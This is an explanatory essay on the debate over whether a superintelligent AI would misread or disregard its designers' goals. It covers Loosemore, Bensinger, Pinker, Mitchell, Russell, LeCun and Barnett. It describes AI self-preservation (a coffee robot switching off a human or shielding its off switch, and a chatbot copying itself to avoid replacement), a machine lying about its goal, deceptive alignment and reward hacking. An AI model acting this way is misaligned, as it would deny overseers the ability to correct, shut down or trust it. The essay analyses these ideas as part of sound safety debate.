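A wrong goal is the designers' mistake, whereas the other three describe the machine. Some of the four can occur together. The smile counter, for example, has a wrong goal from the start. It is also ignorant while it is too simple to understand people, and once it understands them, it disregards what it knows.

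Some texts use more than one meaning. When Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) write in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that "it is difficult to specify what we want", they are worried about giving a machine the wrong goal. But the Golem Genie meant to illustrate this worry goes wrong because it takes its instructions literally.

| Text | Main meaning | How the machine goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
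| Loosemore's article, 2012 | Ignorance | It "could not understand the difference" between pleasure and a drip |
| Marcus, 2012 | Literalness | It gives people what they asked for, like a genie |
| Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012 | Wrong goal, illustrated by literalness | It recognizes only precise rules and values |
| Bensinger, 2013 | Wrong goal and disregard | It knows what people meant but doesn't care |
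| Loosemore's restatement, 2013 | Disregard | It knows that its plan comes from a design flaw |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Wrong goal and disregard | It may understand that its makers meant something else |
| Loosemore's papers, 2014 and 2015 | Disregard, which he connects with literalness | It knows that its reasoning can fail but acts as if it can't |

Loosemore first attacked the idea of a machine that didn't understand what its designers wanted. By the end of 2013 he was attacking the idea of a machine that understood and carried on regardless, which is much closer to the one Bensinger argued was possible.

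### What Loosemore said he had not said

Bensinger's 2013 essay quotes two passages in which Loosemore argues that a confused machine would be no threat and would never have become powerful. Immediately afterwards, Bensinger writes that "the suggestion, then, is" to build a machine that follows the real meaning of instructions and tell it to satisfy people's preferences. Neither passage suggests this. In both, Loosemore was describing what a confused machine would be unable to do.

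In the 2013 comments, Loosemore complained that Bensinger "insists on talking about something that I did not say in that article". He called it a red herring and said he had tried to explain the mistake without being drawn into a debate about it.

Even a sympathetic commenter attributed a similar proposal to Loosemore, that of telling a machine in plain English to make people happy. The commenter rather liked the idea, reasoning that a formal definition of happiness might fail catastrophically if it contained a single error. An instruction in English could fail too, but the commenter expected the worst result to resemble "With Folded Hands", a science fiction story in which robots protect people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do.

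Bensinger replied that the machine would have to convert the English into a representation of its own, so using English would only add another stage at which something could go wrong. Loosemore told the commenter, "I am not at all saying that." He explained that he had been dissecting other people's claims and had made none of his own about how a machine's motivation should work.

Loosemore's complaint is fair with respect to the design proposal, and several of the difficulties in Bensinger's essay apply only to that proposal. But the essay's main point bears on the 2012 article, because Bensinger denied that the dangerous machine would be as ignorant as Loosemore supposed. Bensinger said less about Loosemore's second passage, on the machine's development.

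### The exchange on Bensinger's blog

Bensinger and Loosemore continued the argument on Bensinger's blog, partly because the discussion on LessWrong had turned unpleasant. Yudkowsky had insulted Loosemore there, and readers had voted down Loosemore's comments until the site hid them. Bensinger pointed out that the site had also hidden some of Yudkowsky's comments, and advised Loosemore to keep to the substance. Loosemore declared the LessWrong conversation over. The clearest statement of his argument therefore came at the end of a long exchange on the blog, and people on LessWrong debated extracts from it.

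A LessWrong reader who went through most of the blog exchange summarized it by listing the openings of Loosemore's replies, which repeatedly told Bensinger that he had missed the point. Bensinger eventually wrote, "I think I've addressed your concerns quite directly." He promised to respond to everything in Loosemore's last message so that nobody could say he had avoided the core of it, but Loosemore's next reply began, "Rob, it happened again."

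The reader suggested that Bensinger might understand Loosemore perfectly well and simply disagree, and had looked for a reply in which Loosemore made a particular effort to address the core of Bensinger's argument but found none. Loosemore answered that the whole debate was supposed to be about *his* argument. This is a weak defence, since a debate about an argument includes the objections to it. But the reader's summary left out most of what both men wrote, so it is better evidence of Loosemore's manner than of the merits of his case.

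### Loosemore's restatement

Loosemore then rewrote his claim, removing the language that he thought had set Bensinger off in the wrong direction. He believed that it was now "IMPOSSIBLE for Rob to misinterpret it". The new version is a story:

1. A machine announces that its goal is to bring about a certain class of results, X, and describes X in words.
2. Its designers find that its goal code is consistent with the description.
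3. One day the code prescribes an action that violates every feature of X the machine has described.
4. The machine admits that the action results from a design flaw and will have drastic consequences of a kind it has always tried to avoid. It also knows that it could prevent them by turning itself off for a small update.
5. It goes ahead.

Loosemore added that the goal code would "OBVIOUSLY" include a check comparing the outcome of each action with the description of X. If the two conflicted, the machine would treat the code as defective and shut it down for adjustment.

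This is a better argument than the one about ignorance, because in it the machine has all the knowledge that Bensinger said it would have. Loosemore complained that both Bensinger and the reader had so far ignored it. The reader pointed out that Loosemore had declared it a success without waiting for Bensinger to reply, and then answered the argument directly.

In the reader's version of the story, the machine's goal was always Z, never X, and everything the machine does fits Z perfectly. The reader suggested that the machine's description of its goal might still have matched X because the machine was lying, was not yet clever enough to describe the goal well, or had simplified a description that would take days to give in full. The programmers would miss the difference because the goal code was too complicated for them to understand fully.

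The reader agreed with Loosemore that the machine would be "pretty incoherent" if its goal were X, but argued that its behaviour would be "perfectly, terrifyingly coherent" if its goal were Z.

On this point the two sides did answer each other. Loosemore held that a machine that acts on a known design error is incoherent, and proponents held that it is coherent. The reader's answer shows that both can be right, depending on whether the goal is X or Z. They still had to settle which of these goals the machine in the catastrophe scenarios had.

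### Whether the goal was right to begin with

Loosemore replied that he and the reader were "both bound by the terms of a scenario that someone else has set". In that scenario, he said, the machine sincerely believes it is pursuing its original goal of making people happy. As evidence, he cited a radio interview in which, by his account, Muehlhauser had described a machine that put people on a dopamine drip and sincerely thought it was making them happy. He set aside the case of a machine that had a different goal or lied, calling it "a story for another day".

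The reader asked him where proponents say that the goal code starts out working correctly. The difficulty was getting the right goal into the machine, so a story that began with the right goal left out that step.

Loosemore's reading fits the early wording of Muehlhauser's FAQ, which gave the machine "motivations of benevolence", but it fits Marcus's example much less well. In his 2015 essay, Loosemore wrote that Marcus's machine "has good intentions (it wants to make us happy)". Marcus had written only that someone programmed the computer to maximize human pleasure. If pleasure means the feeling that the drip produces, the machine has no good intentions to violate, and the drip does exactly what the machine's goal requires.

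The two also disagreed about the check. The reader thought that a machine smarter than its makers would find a way around any fail-safe that kept it from Z. Loosemore answered that the check was part of X, so the machine would want to carry it out as much as it wanted anything else. He was right that the reader had treated the check as an external obstacle. But if the machine wants to carry out the check, and the check works, it stops at the third stage of the story. The contradiction arises because Loosemore gives the machine a working check and then has it behave as though it had none.

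Another commenter asked how anyone would write the check, since someone has to decide which inconsistencies matter. If the machine counts every difference from the description, it will shut down whenever it tries something new. If it counts fewer, it may miss some that people would care about. It might also treat its goal code as the full definition of X, and then nothing the code prescribed could conflict with X.

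The same commenter didn't think a sudden change in behaviour showed that a machine was broken. Suppose a robot's goal is to fetch a banana as quickly as possible, and a few people are guarding the banana. With no special resources, the robot says it will persuade the guards to hand it over. A smarter version finds a route out of their sight. If someone gives the robot a plasma cannon, it shoots the guards. Its goal has not changed, but each new ability has given it a faster way to get the banana.

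This explains how a machine could act very differently from how it acted in the past, but it doesn't match Loosemore's story. His machine's action violates every feature of the result it described, whereas the robot does get the banana. If the robot had described its goal as getting the banana without hurting anyone, and really had that goal, it would not shoot. The robot is an example of Z, so it supports the reader's answer rather than showing that a machine pursuing X would behave this way.

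### How much detail a goal contains

In 2015, a commenter suggested that the two sides kept misunderstanding each other because they had different ideas of what a goal is. One side thought it obvious that a goal contains its own details, as if the instruction to make people happy came with "a petabyte" of information about what that meant. The other side also thought its view obvious, but held that a goal leaves the details for the machine to investigate or for people to supply.

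Much of the quarrel depends on whether the machine's goal is already complete. Loosemore's charge of incoherence works against a machine whose goal leaves the details open, since people's protests about the dopamine drip are then evidence about that goal, but the proponents' reply works if the goal is complete, because the machine then has nothing to misread.

In the exchange headed *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a defender of the risk argument wrote that an AI does not expect its goal statement to be fallible. A critic asked, "Which AI?", and complained that the defender was treating a fact about some architectures as a universal truth. The defender took the statement to mean only that programs execute their code, which nobody would dispute.

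Having a fixed goal means more than executing code, since a program that revises its goals whenever people object is also executing its code. The defender added that the open problem was how to give a machine the right values. The critic replied that most other people working on AI weren't thinking in terms of "giving" values, by which the critic meant hard-coding them.

Loosemore had asked for someone to quote his words and show where his argument went wrong. One frustrated commenter tried to write a summary that both sides could accept. The commenter wrote that everyone was discussing machines that have a goal "misaligned with human values" and are motivated by it anyway, and that Loosemore had pointed out that a machine that understood concepts and nuance would realize such a misalignment was possible. This summary is fair to much of what Loosemore wrote, but it starts from the assumption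 that the machine's goal is Z, which he had refused to accept in 2013.

### Whether the scenarios were only illustrations

Loosemore said in 2015 that his paper addressed scenarios in which a machine has goals "ostensibly favorable to humankind" and carries them out disastrously. As he understood the problem, engineers "could not get the AI to stay true" however hard they tried. The word "stay" shows that he thought proponents were describing a machine that began with the right goal and departed from it, but they were mainly worried that it would never have the right goal.

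Marcus's article supports the commenter who called the scenarios "merely illustrative" of a wider range of failures. In the passage that Loosemore quotes, Marcus introduces the drip with "for example" and then says that "almost any easy solution" leads to some variation on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Showing that engineers would prevent the drip addresses only one of these solutions.

This is a good reply to some of what Loosemore wrote. For instance, his suggestion to move efficiency down a machine's list of priorities addressed only one scenario, and proponents could produce another that it didn't cover. But the reply doesn't answer his charge of incoherence, because he thought all the scenarios shared the same contradiction, and if he was right, a new one would contain it too. The commenter recognized that Loosemore wasn't only claiming that people could avoid these particular disasters,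 but also expected certain features of AI to make it careful and benevolent in general. To answer that broader claim, proponents need the distinction between X and Z rather than more examples.

Loosemore also had a reason to judge the stories as they were told. In the IEET version of his essay, he complained about a "viral torrent of magazine articles, blogs and documentaries". Most of their audience would know the drip or the smiley faces but not the general argument behind them. If these stories persuade people that AI is dangerous, critics are entitled to ask whether they make sense, and proponents can't dismiss the question by saying that the details don't matter.

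### Whether proponents invited the objection

Some of the proponents' wording does suggest a machine that is bad at understanding people. "Literalness" is an obvious example, since people usually call someone literal-minded for failing to see what a speaker means. Comparisons with genies also suggest that the danger lies in how the machine interprets a wish. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky calls his Outcome Pump "a genie of the second class" and adds, "No wish is safe."

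Even Bensinger, in the essay meant to clear up the confusion, wrote that a machine might "misunderstand (or misvalue)" the unstated goals behind a request. These are very different faults, because better information would help a machine that misunderstands the goals, but one that misvalues them may already know exactly what they are.

One commenter on Bensinger's essay went further and predicted that a machine given orders in English would have a strong motive to "intentionally misunderstand" them. The commenter argued that such a machine tries to maximize its own opinion of how well it has carried out the order, so if it can edit the part of itself that understands English, it gains by deciding that the order meant something easy.

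Someone replied that the machine would judge any such change by its present understanding of the order and so would have no reason to adopt a convenient misunderstanding. The phrase is also confusing, because a machine has to know what an order means before it can misunderstand it on purpose.

There is also good evidence against the charge. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the problem as giving a machine the right goals before it improves itself beyond human control. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so its story can't be about a clever machine that fails to understand. Genies don't have to be stupid either, since many understand a wish well enough to twist it. Yudkowsky had accepted in 2006 that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile.

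The wording therefore partly excuses Loosemore's 2012 article, in which he took the machine to be ignorant. It excuses his later papers less, because by then the title of Bensinger's essay stated the correction. In 2015, Loosemore still wrote that the machines in these scenarios go wrong through "peculiar interpretations of forms of words". That describes a genie fairly well, but a machine that maximizes a utility function may have no words to interpret.

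## Restatements by researchers and commentators since 2015

The psychologist Steven Pinker published the best-known restatement of the objection in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. *Popular Science* printed an adapted version that spring as *We’re told to fear robots*. Pinker compares the fear of a literal-minded machine to the stories of the genie who grants three wishes and King Midas, who turned his food and his family into gold. His examples include the dopamine drip, the jars, the smiley faces, and a machine that floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam.

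Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting". He says they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He says they also require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to wreak havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He repeated both complaints almost word for word in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). His complaint about the designers is step 4 of the objection, and his complaint about the machine combines steps 1 and 2.

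### Weighing conflicting goals

Pinker also offers something close to an argument for step 3. Loosemore thought a machine would balance many considerations if engineers built it from weak constraints. Pinker expects any intelligent machine to do this, because he thinks the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", so engineers could not forget to install it. He says the same about working out what a speaker means in context, and writes that only in a television comedy like *Get Smart* does a robot respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it.

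This describes ordinary intelligent behaviour well, but a machine can weigh only the goals it has. Suppose heavy rain has raised the water behind the dam. The machine can release the water quickly, which restores the right level at once but floods 300 houses, or slowly, which floods no houses but leaves the water 2 metres too high for a while. It loses 10 points for each metre the water is too high, plus some number of points for each flooded house. The table uses three invented values for the points lost per house.

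| Points lost per flooded house | Quick release | Slow release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | Quick |
| 0.05 | −15 | −20 | Quick |
| 1 | −300 | −20 | Slow |

The machine weighs its goals perfectly in all three cases. It floods the town whenever the penalty per house is less than about 0.07 points, and greater intelligence would not change that threshold. Pinker could answer that no engineer would set the penalty at zero. He may be right, but he would be relying on the engineers' good sense, and they could more easily overlook a penalty that was merely too low.

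His own account of intelligence makes step 3 harder for him to defend. Earlier in the same article, he argues against the fear that clever machines will want to conquer people. He says intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Proponents agree, since this view is close to the orthogonality thesis, and it is one of their reasons for rejecting step 3.

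Pinker also describes intelligence as a collection of software "gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain domains. This gives him a reason to doubt that any machine will become all-powerful, because it would have to learn about the world one domain at a time. The same description also weakens step 2, because it fits Bensinger's view that understanding people is a separate skill.

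The roboticist Rodney Brooks claimed that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society while pursuing goals people had set it, without understanding how it was causing them problems. Stuart Russell quotes him in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. Russell replies that such a program is inevitable, given how Brooks sets up the case. He argues that if the best plan for achieving the machine's goals causes problems for people, they must have left something they value out of those goals. The machine may well be aware of the problems, but they are "none of its concern".

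Russell's reply is a good one to anyone who thinks Brooks's claim shows that the machine would be safe. It doesn't refute the claim itself, which is only that the machine would understand the problems it was causing. Russell accepts that it might. He is also too quick to conclude that people must have left something out of the machine's goals. In the middle row of the table, the goals include the houses, but the machine floods them anyway because they have too little weight.

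Brooks has a more general doubt about such scenarios. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, a 2017 article in *MIT Technology Review*, he imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton had no scientific understanding of electricity, so he might guess that the phone would work forever, or that it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks everyone misjudges technology in this way when it is far enough from what they know. His warning applies to proponents who describe a superintelligence's plans in detail, but equally to claims about what a superintelligence would be certain to understand.

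### Goals that develop with common sense

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a fuller reason to believe step 3. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), an opinion article for *The New York Times*, she discusses Russell's example of a superintelligent climate control system given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. The system decides to do this by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell thinks it is implausible that a machine could surpass the flexibility of a human mind and keep the speed and programmability of a computer, yet lack common sense.

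She argues that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system that can't easily be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. If people ever build a machine with general intelligence, she expects it to be embedded in human society and culture, so its goals will develop along with its other abilities rather than simply being "inserted". She expects the machine to pursue those goals with the common sense, values and social judgment "without which general intelligence cannot exist".

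Mitchell supports this by citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". People's neurons carry out elaborate calculations all the time, but nobody can use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might similarly have no access to the fast arithmetic in its own circuits. This is a reason to doubt that a machine would have all the strengths of both a person and a computer. But a machine that couldn't use its own circuits for arithmetic could still use a calculator, so the lack of access might not limit it much.

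Mitchell's claim is stronger than Loosemore's. Loosemore thought one class of designs would keep its goals separate from its knowledge of people, and that engineers should choose another class. Mitchell doubts that any general intelligence could have such a separate goal. If she is right, Bensinger's timing argument fails, because people would never write a goal for a system that comes to understand them only later.

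Mitchell acknowledges that she can't prove this. Her main evidence comes from people, and it supports only part of her claim. Human goals do develop together with common sense, but a successful swindler has plenty of social judgment and uses it to choose victims. Growing up among people teaches almost everyone what others want, and usually teaches them to care about it, but some people don't learn to care.

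The programmer Maciej Ceglowski made a related argument in a 2016 talk about Bostrom's book. He disputed the orthogonality thesis, saying that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations and that a machine with the goal of making paperclips would probably spend its time writing poems about them. He supported this view mostly with jokes. Unlike Pinker, he didn't accuse proponents of imagining a stupid machine. He described the proponents' genie as "hyperintelligent" and said that, on their account, the trouble came from people who assumed too much about how minds behave.

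In his article, Russell replies to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would develop the right goals by itself. He says David Hume refuted this in the eighteenth century, and he gives the example of a self-driving car. Its owner can enter any address as the destination, and making the car a better driver won't cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. He adds that reinforcement learning algorithms accept any reward signal.

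The car is a weak example against Mitchell, because a car that follows directions doesn't have general intelligence, and she could deny that anything with general intelligence would take its goals from outside. Reinforcement learning is a better example, because it is a general method and engineers already choose the reward. But neither example shows what a general intelligence would be like. Russell's reply shows that Mitchell has not ruled out his climate machine, but she may still be right that nobody will build one.

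Mitchell held much the same view in April 2026, when *Quanta Magazine* interviewed her for *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would realize that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Mitchell called this a very old argument that rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, she said, they don't try to accumulate all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them.

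They don't, but people who fetch coffee also want to keep their friends and stay out of prison. Hinton's argument is most convincing for a machine that has no other goals, so Mitchell's example is relevant to how likely such a machine is, but not to how it would behave.

The same article corrects a story that Hinton told in a 2025 lecture, in which a chatbot copied itself to another server after researchers told it that they were going to replace it. Hinton took this as evidence that the chatbot didn't want anyone to shut it down. According to *Quanta*, transcripts from Apollo Research show that a person had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and had said that nothing else mattered. The researchers had also given it an email that explained the planned replacement and how the chatbot might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had based his remarks on a paragraph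 in a document about Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

The transcripts are a good reason not to think the chatbot has a will to live. They are less useful against Russell's claim that a machine will try to preserve itself only because it can't achieve its goal otherwise. An objector can fairly add that the instruction was absurd and that no sensible operator would give it.

Recent systems have not changed Mitchell's mind about single-minded machines, but they do worry her. She thinks people overestimate these systems and trust them with things they shouldn't, which is close to Bundy's concern about dumb machines. She also said that systems let loose in the world with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". She and the proponents agree that a machine doesn't need real desires to do serious harm.

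### The robot that fetches coffee

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do", and that people have this drive because they evolved by natural selection, which AI systems did not. The article does not discuss whether a machine could misread its instructions, so it is not a version of the dumb-superintelligence objection. They even wrote that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, which is what worries proponents of the AI-risk argument.

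LeCun made the objection in the argument that followed on Facebook. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. Russell's example is that a robot would need to avoid being switched off in order to fetch the coffee.

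In the exchange, he gave a more exact version using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chances of what happens next and the rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is 1%, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot would press it even without hatred or a survival instinct.

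LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines yet "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which he agreed was true, but he said nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

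This is Pinker's complaint about the designers. LeCun's version doesn't need steps 2 and 3, because the engineers understand what people want and build the correction into the machine. His argument belongs with step 4, though he expects engineers to prevent many errors before any test could reveal them. Loosemore wanted separate checking code that could veto a plan, whereas LeCun would put "safeguard terms" in the objective itself, so that the machine loses points for doing harm.

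Suppose engineers add a penalty of 1,000 points for harming a person, and the robot can also put a shield around its off switch.

| Action | Chance of fetching the coffee | Score for coffee alone | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human and the switch alone | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switch off the human | 100% | 1 | −999 |
| Shield the off switch | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The safeguard works as LeCun intended, because the robot no longer harms anyone. But it now prefers the shield, and nobody can switch it off.

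Zador had similarly suggested that an all-powerful robot would have countless ways to survive without killing people, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. If engineers added a penalty for shields, the robot might send the human out on an errand instead. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to write them all into an objective. He also expected companies to have strong reasons to start making money from their systems before the systems were safe enough.

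Zador's better argument was that killing the human might not be the best solution, because a robot that attacks people risks retaliation. Suppose pressing the button to kill the human carried a 5% chance that other people would destroy the robot before it got the coffee. Pressing it would then be worth only 0.95 of the coffee's value, and the robot would do better to leave the human alone. Zador compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but not very natural.

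Russell replied that the button was the best solution to the problem as he had defined it. He was right, and his model proves that a machine can have a reason to disable people even if nobody built in a desire for power. It doesn't show how often real machines would have such a reason. The threat of retaliation would restrain a weak robot, but would do less to restrain one that could overpower everybody, as the machines in the takeover scenarios could.

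LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself, so people can turn it off. This is true of a task that ends, but the climate machine would have to keep carbon dioxide at the right level indefinitely. He also expected that people could build a second machine solely to neutralize a dangerous one, and thought the second machine would always win if the two had similar computing resources. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who tried to summarize both sides, took Russell to be worried that these defensive machines would have weapons and might also have the wrong values.

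### Objectives that people can change

LeCun didn't expect engineers to foresee everything, but he thought they would have to be rather incompetent not to include a way to add new terms to the objective when a machine behaved badly. Societies already correct people through education and law, and corporations through regulation. He expected machines to be much easier to correct, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

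His example was his own employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clickthroughs (the number of times people click on what they see) several years earlier. About two years before the exchange, it had also stopped using the time people spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument. He said the platform was not very smart but was extremely powerful, because it connected with billions of people for hours every day, and its designers had still given it the wrong objective.

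LeCun found the Facebook story unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad side effects and acted against them. The case supports Russell's point that capable engineers can put a bad objective into a powerful system, which undermines LeCun's comparison with brakes. It also supports LeCun's point that a bad objective need not be permanent, but Facebook could replace the objective because the platform had no means of stopping its engineers.

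Towards the end of the exchange, LeCun suggested the participants might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and do so whenever bad effects emerge. He also wanted an easy way to train parts of a machine's objective through simple interaction, much as adults educate children. He thought they might disagree only about the risk of accidentally producing a powerful machine with a badly designed objective that nobody could modify.

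He treats the ability to modify the objective as a feature that engineers would include. The coffee robot has a reason to remove that feature, because a robot with a new objective might not fetch the coffee. Russell makes the same argument about off switches in his article. He says that a superintelligence would already have thought of the switch, and that expecting to use it is like expecting to beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

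Russell therefore wants to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people specify. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective, like the robot in the off-switch game. Such a machine would have a reason to accept LeCun's updates.

Bengio suggested much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people could solve the problem, but Russell was not. Bengio worried that mistakes would do more damage and leave less time to react as systems grew more powerful.

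LeCun replied to this too, arguing that if people can build AI systems capable of foiling attempts to set their objectives, they can build equally powerful systems to set those objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images or other data and a second, the discriminator, judges them. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If engineers train the first network against a judge that never changes, it ends up repeating whatever kind of output scores best. The dopamine drip would be a similar result, with human happiness in place of images.

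*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* later observed that few of the participants seemed to have changed their minds. A commenter on *Debate between Yann Le Cunn, Stuart Russell and more* thought that people's experience of research might explain this. Some expect to solve problems as they come up, others want to know how to solve them beforehand, and someone who has seen one approach succeed throughout a career will not easily give it up.

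In 2019, LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that arguing about future ones without even the beginnings of a design was like arguing about "the sex of angels". Developers now have agents that carry out multi-step plans, but he has kept his position on safeguards. In 2022 he proposed a design in which a machine plans its actions to minimize a set of costs, some of which its designers hard-wire. In August 2025, he wrote on LinkedIn that designers should build AI systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy.

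Guardrails such as "empathy" and "submission" would cover far more than a penalty for harming people. A robot that submitted to humans would not shield its off switch. But these guardrails are much harder to define than a penalty, so designers who adopted them would again face the problem of value specification.

### Trust that machines have to earn

Pinker's 2019 essay gives a historical reason to trust designers. Rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, because governments and engineers used accident statistics to revise rules and designs. He complains that people who warn about AI ignore this history and write as if engineers will suddenly hand "total control of the physical world to untested machines".

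Russell answers that the same culture of safety produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming. He adds that Pinker misses the point, because a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail and finding ways to prevent those failures. Someone who warns about a badly specified goal is taking part in that culture. Pinker's statistics are still good evidence that societies learn from accidents, but in those cases people survived and could change the rules.

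The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense would not get control of consequential decisions. They reason that organizations let a system make such decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical settings, where a literal-minded system would fail.

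Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot that someone asks to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They say this would happen because of how organizations adopt technology, not by luck.

They rely only on step 4. Their version is better than Loosemore's because it also covers a competent machine with the wrong goal, provided its behaviour looks wrong to the people who decide whether to trust it. A robot that steals paperclips would look wrong to them, but an advertising program that learns what people will click on might not.

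They also discuss the treacherous turn, which they call deceptive alignment. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem, though an important one. They say developers can use AI to help detect deception and can also examine the inside of a system, though how much this would reveal depends on the system's design and on how much people invest in methods for understanding it. Other protections, such as financial controls and safety regulations, don't depend on the system.

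This answer is more serious than Pinker's or LeCun's, but it assumes that detection will keep up with deception. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to have proved that it will. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements could settle whether the asteroid would hit, and Narayanan and Kapoor hope that research can similarly reduce the uncertainty about misaligned AI. Their conclusion is therefore much weaker than Pinker's claim that the scenarios are self-refuting.

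Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Russell that some designs are riskier than others. Reinforcement learning is notorious for going wrong when developers use it to optimize a single objective over a long period. One program that was supposed to win a boat race instead learned to circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points. Narayanan and Kapoor expect programs like this to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, which is less predictable than a game.

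They have since turned to measuring whether an AI agent deserves trust. A paper they wrote with others, announced by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in February 2026, proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. They still describe their work as part of the normal-technology project, but their argument about the paperclip robot depends on organizations checking that a system performs reliably before they let it make important decisions. An organization that checks only accuracy could trust a system too soon.

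## The 2023 argument from language models

Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot fails because it takes a request too literally. They described it in 2025, two years after people began using AI systems that seldom made this mistake. One of these was GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Someone who asked it how to get an elderly mother out of a burning building would get advice to call the fire brigade, not to blow up the gas main.

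Many people concluded that the genie stories had been wrong. In the popular version of the argument, Yudkowsky had made it sound very hard to give a machine common sense, but GPT-4 turned out to have plenty of it, so he and his colleagues should become more optimistic. This argument works against anyone who expected a powerful AI to be bad at understanding people, but not against Yudkowsky, who had accepted in 2006 that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile.

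### Barnett's narrower claim

Matthew Barnett tried to repair the argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a LessWrong post. He agreed that nobody at MIRI had expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. So many readers missed this that he added a warning about it at the top of the post.

His subject was value specification, which he also calls value identification: getting a function that rates outcomes about as well as ordinary people do. He thinks MIRI's researchers expected two separate difficulties:

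- getting hold of such a function
- getting an AI to care about maximizing it

Barnett saw GPT-4 as evidence about the function. Because the model gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people intend, he thought it was probably on the way to a solution "about as good as humans". He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he left open how hard it would be to make an AI care. But he argued that if one of the two difficulties has shrunk, people who had expected both should now think the whole problem is somewhat easier.

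### Knowledge that people can query

An AI may know what people value without giving anyone a usable function. The machine that counts smiles knows that its designers would hate to live in jars. If they asked it to rate that outcome, it might lie or say nothing, and they would have no other way to find out what it knows. Barnett thought GPT-4 was different because it reports its judgments openly, in words that people can read and a program can use.

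For example, a program could send a model this question: "Everyone on Earth now lives in a jar, with a brain rewired to feel constant happiness. Nobody agreed to this. How good is this outcome, from 0 to 10?" A model like GPT-4 would very probably answer with a number near 0. The table shows the two plans from the start of the dispute again, but replaces the happiness that people report with invented examples of the ratings a model might give.

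| Plan | Utility from reported happiness | Utility from the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and less poverty | 7.8 | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8 |
| Jars | 9.0 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

A machine that maximizes the second function leaves people out of the jars, and nobody had to write down what is wrong with jars.

Bensinger wondered what this added, since designers could always have asked a person. Barnett answered that having the function in a computer is very valuable. He has a good case, because training a system can take millions of judgments, more than any person could supply. Developers had already begun to work this way. In 2022, Anthropic described a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers using a list of written principles, and these comparisons help train the final system.

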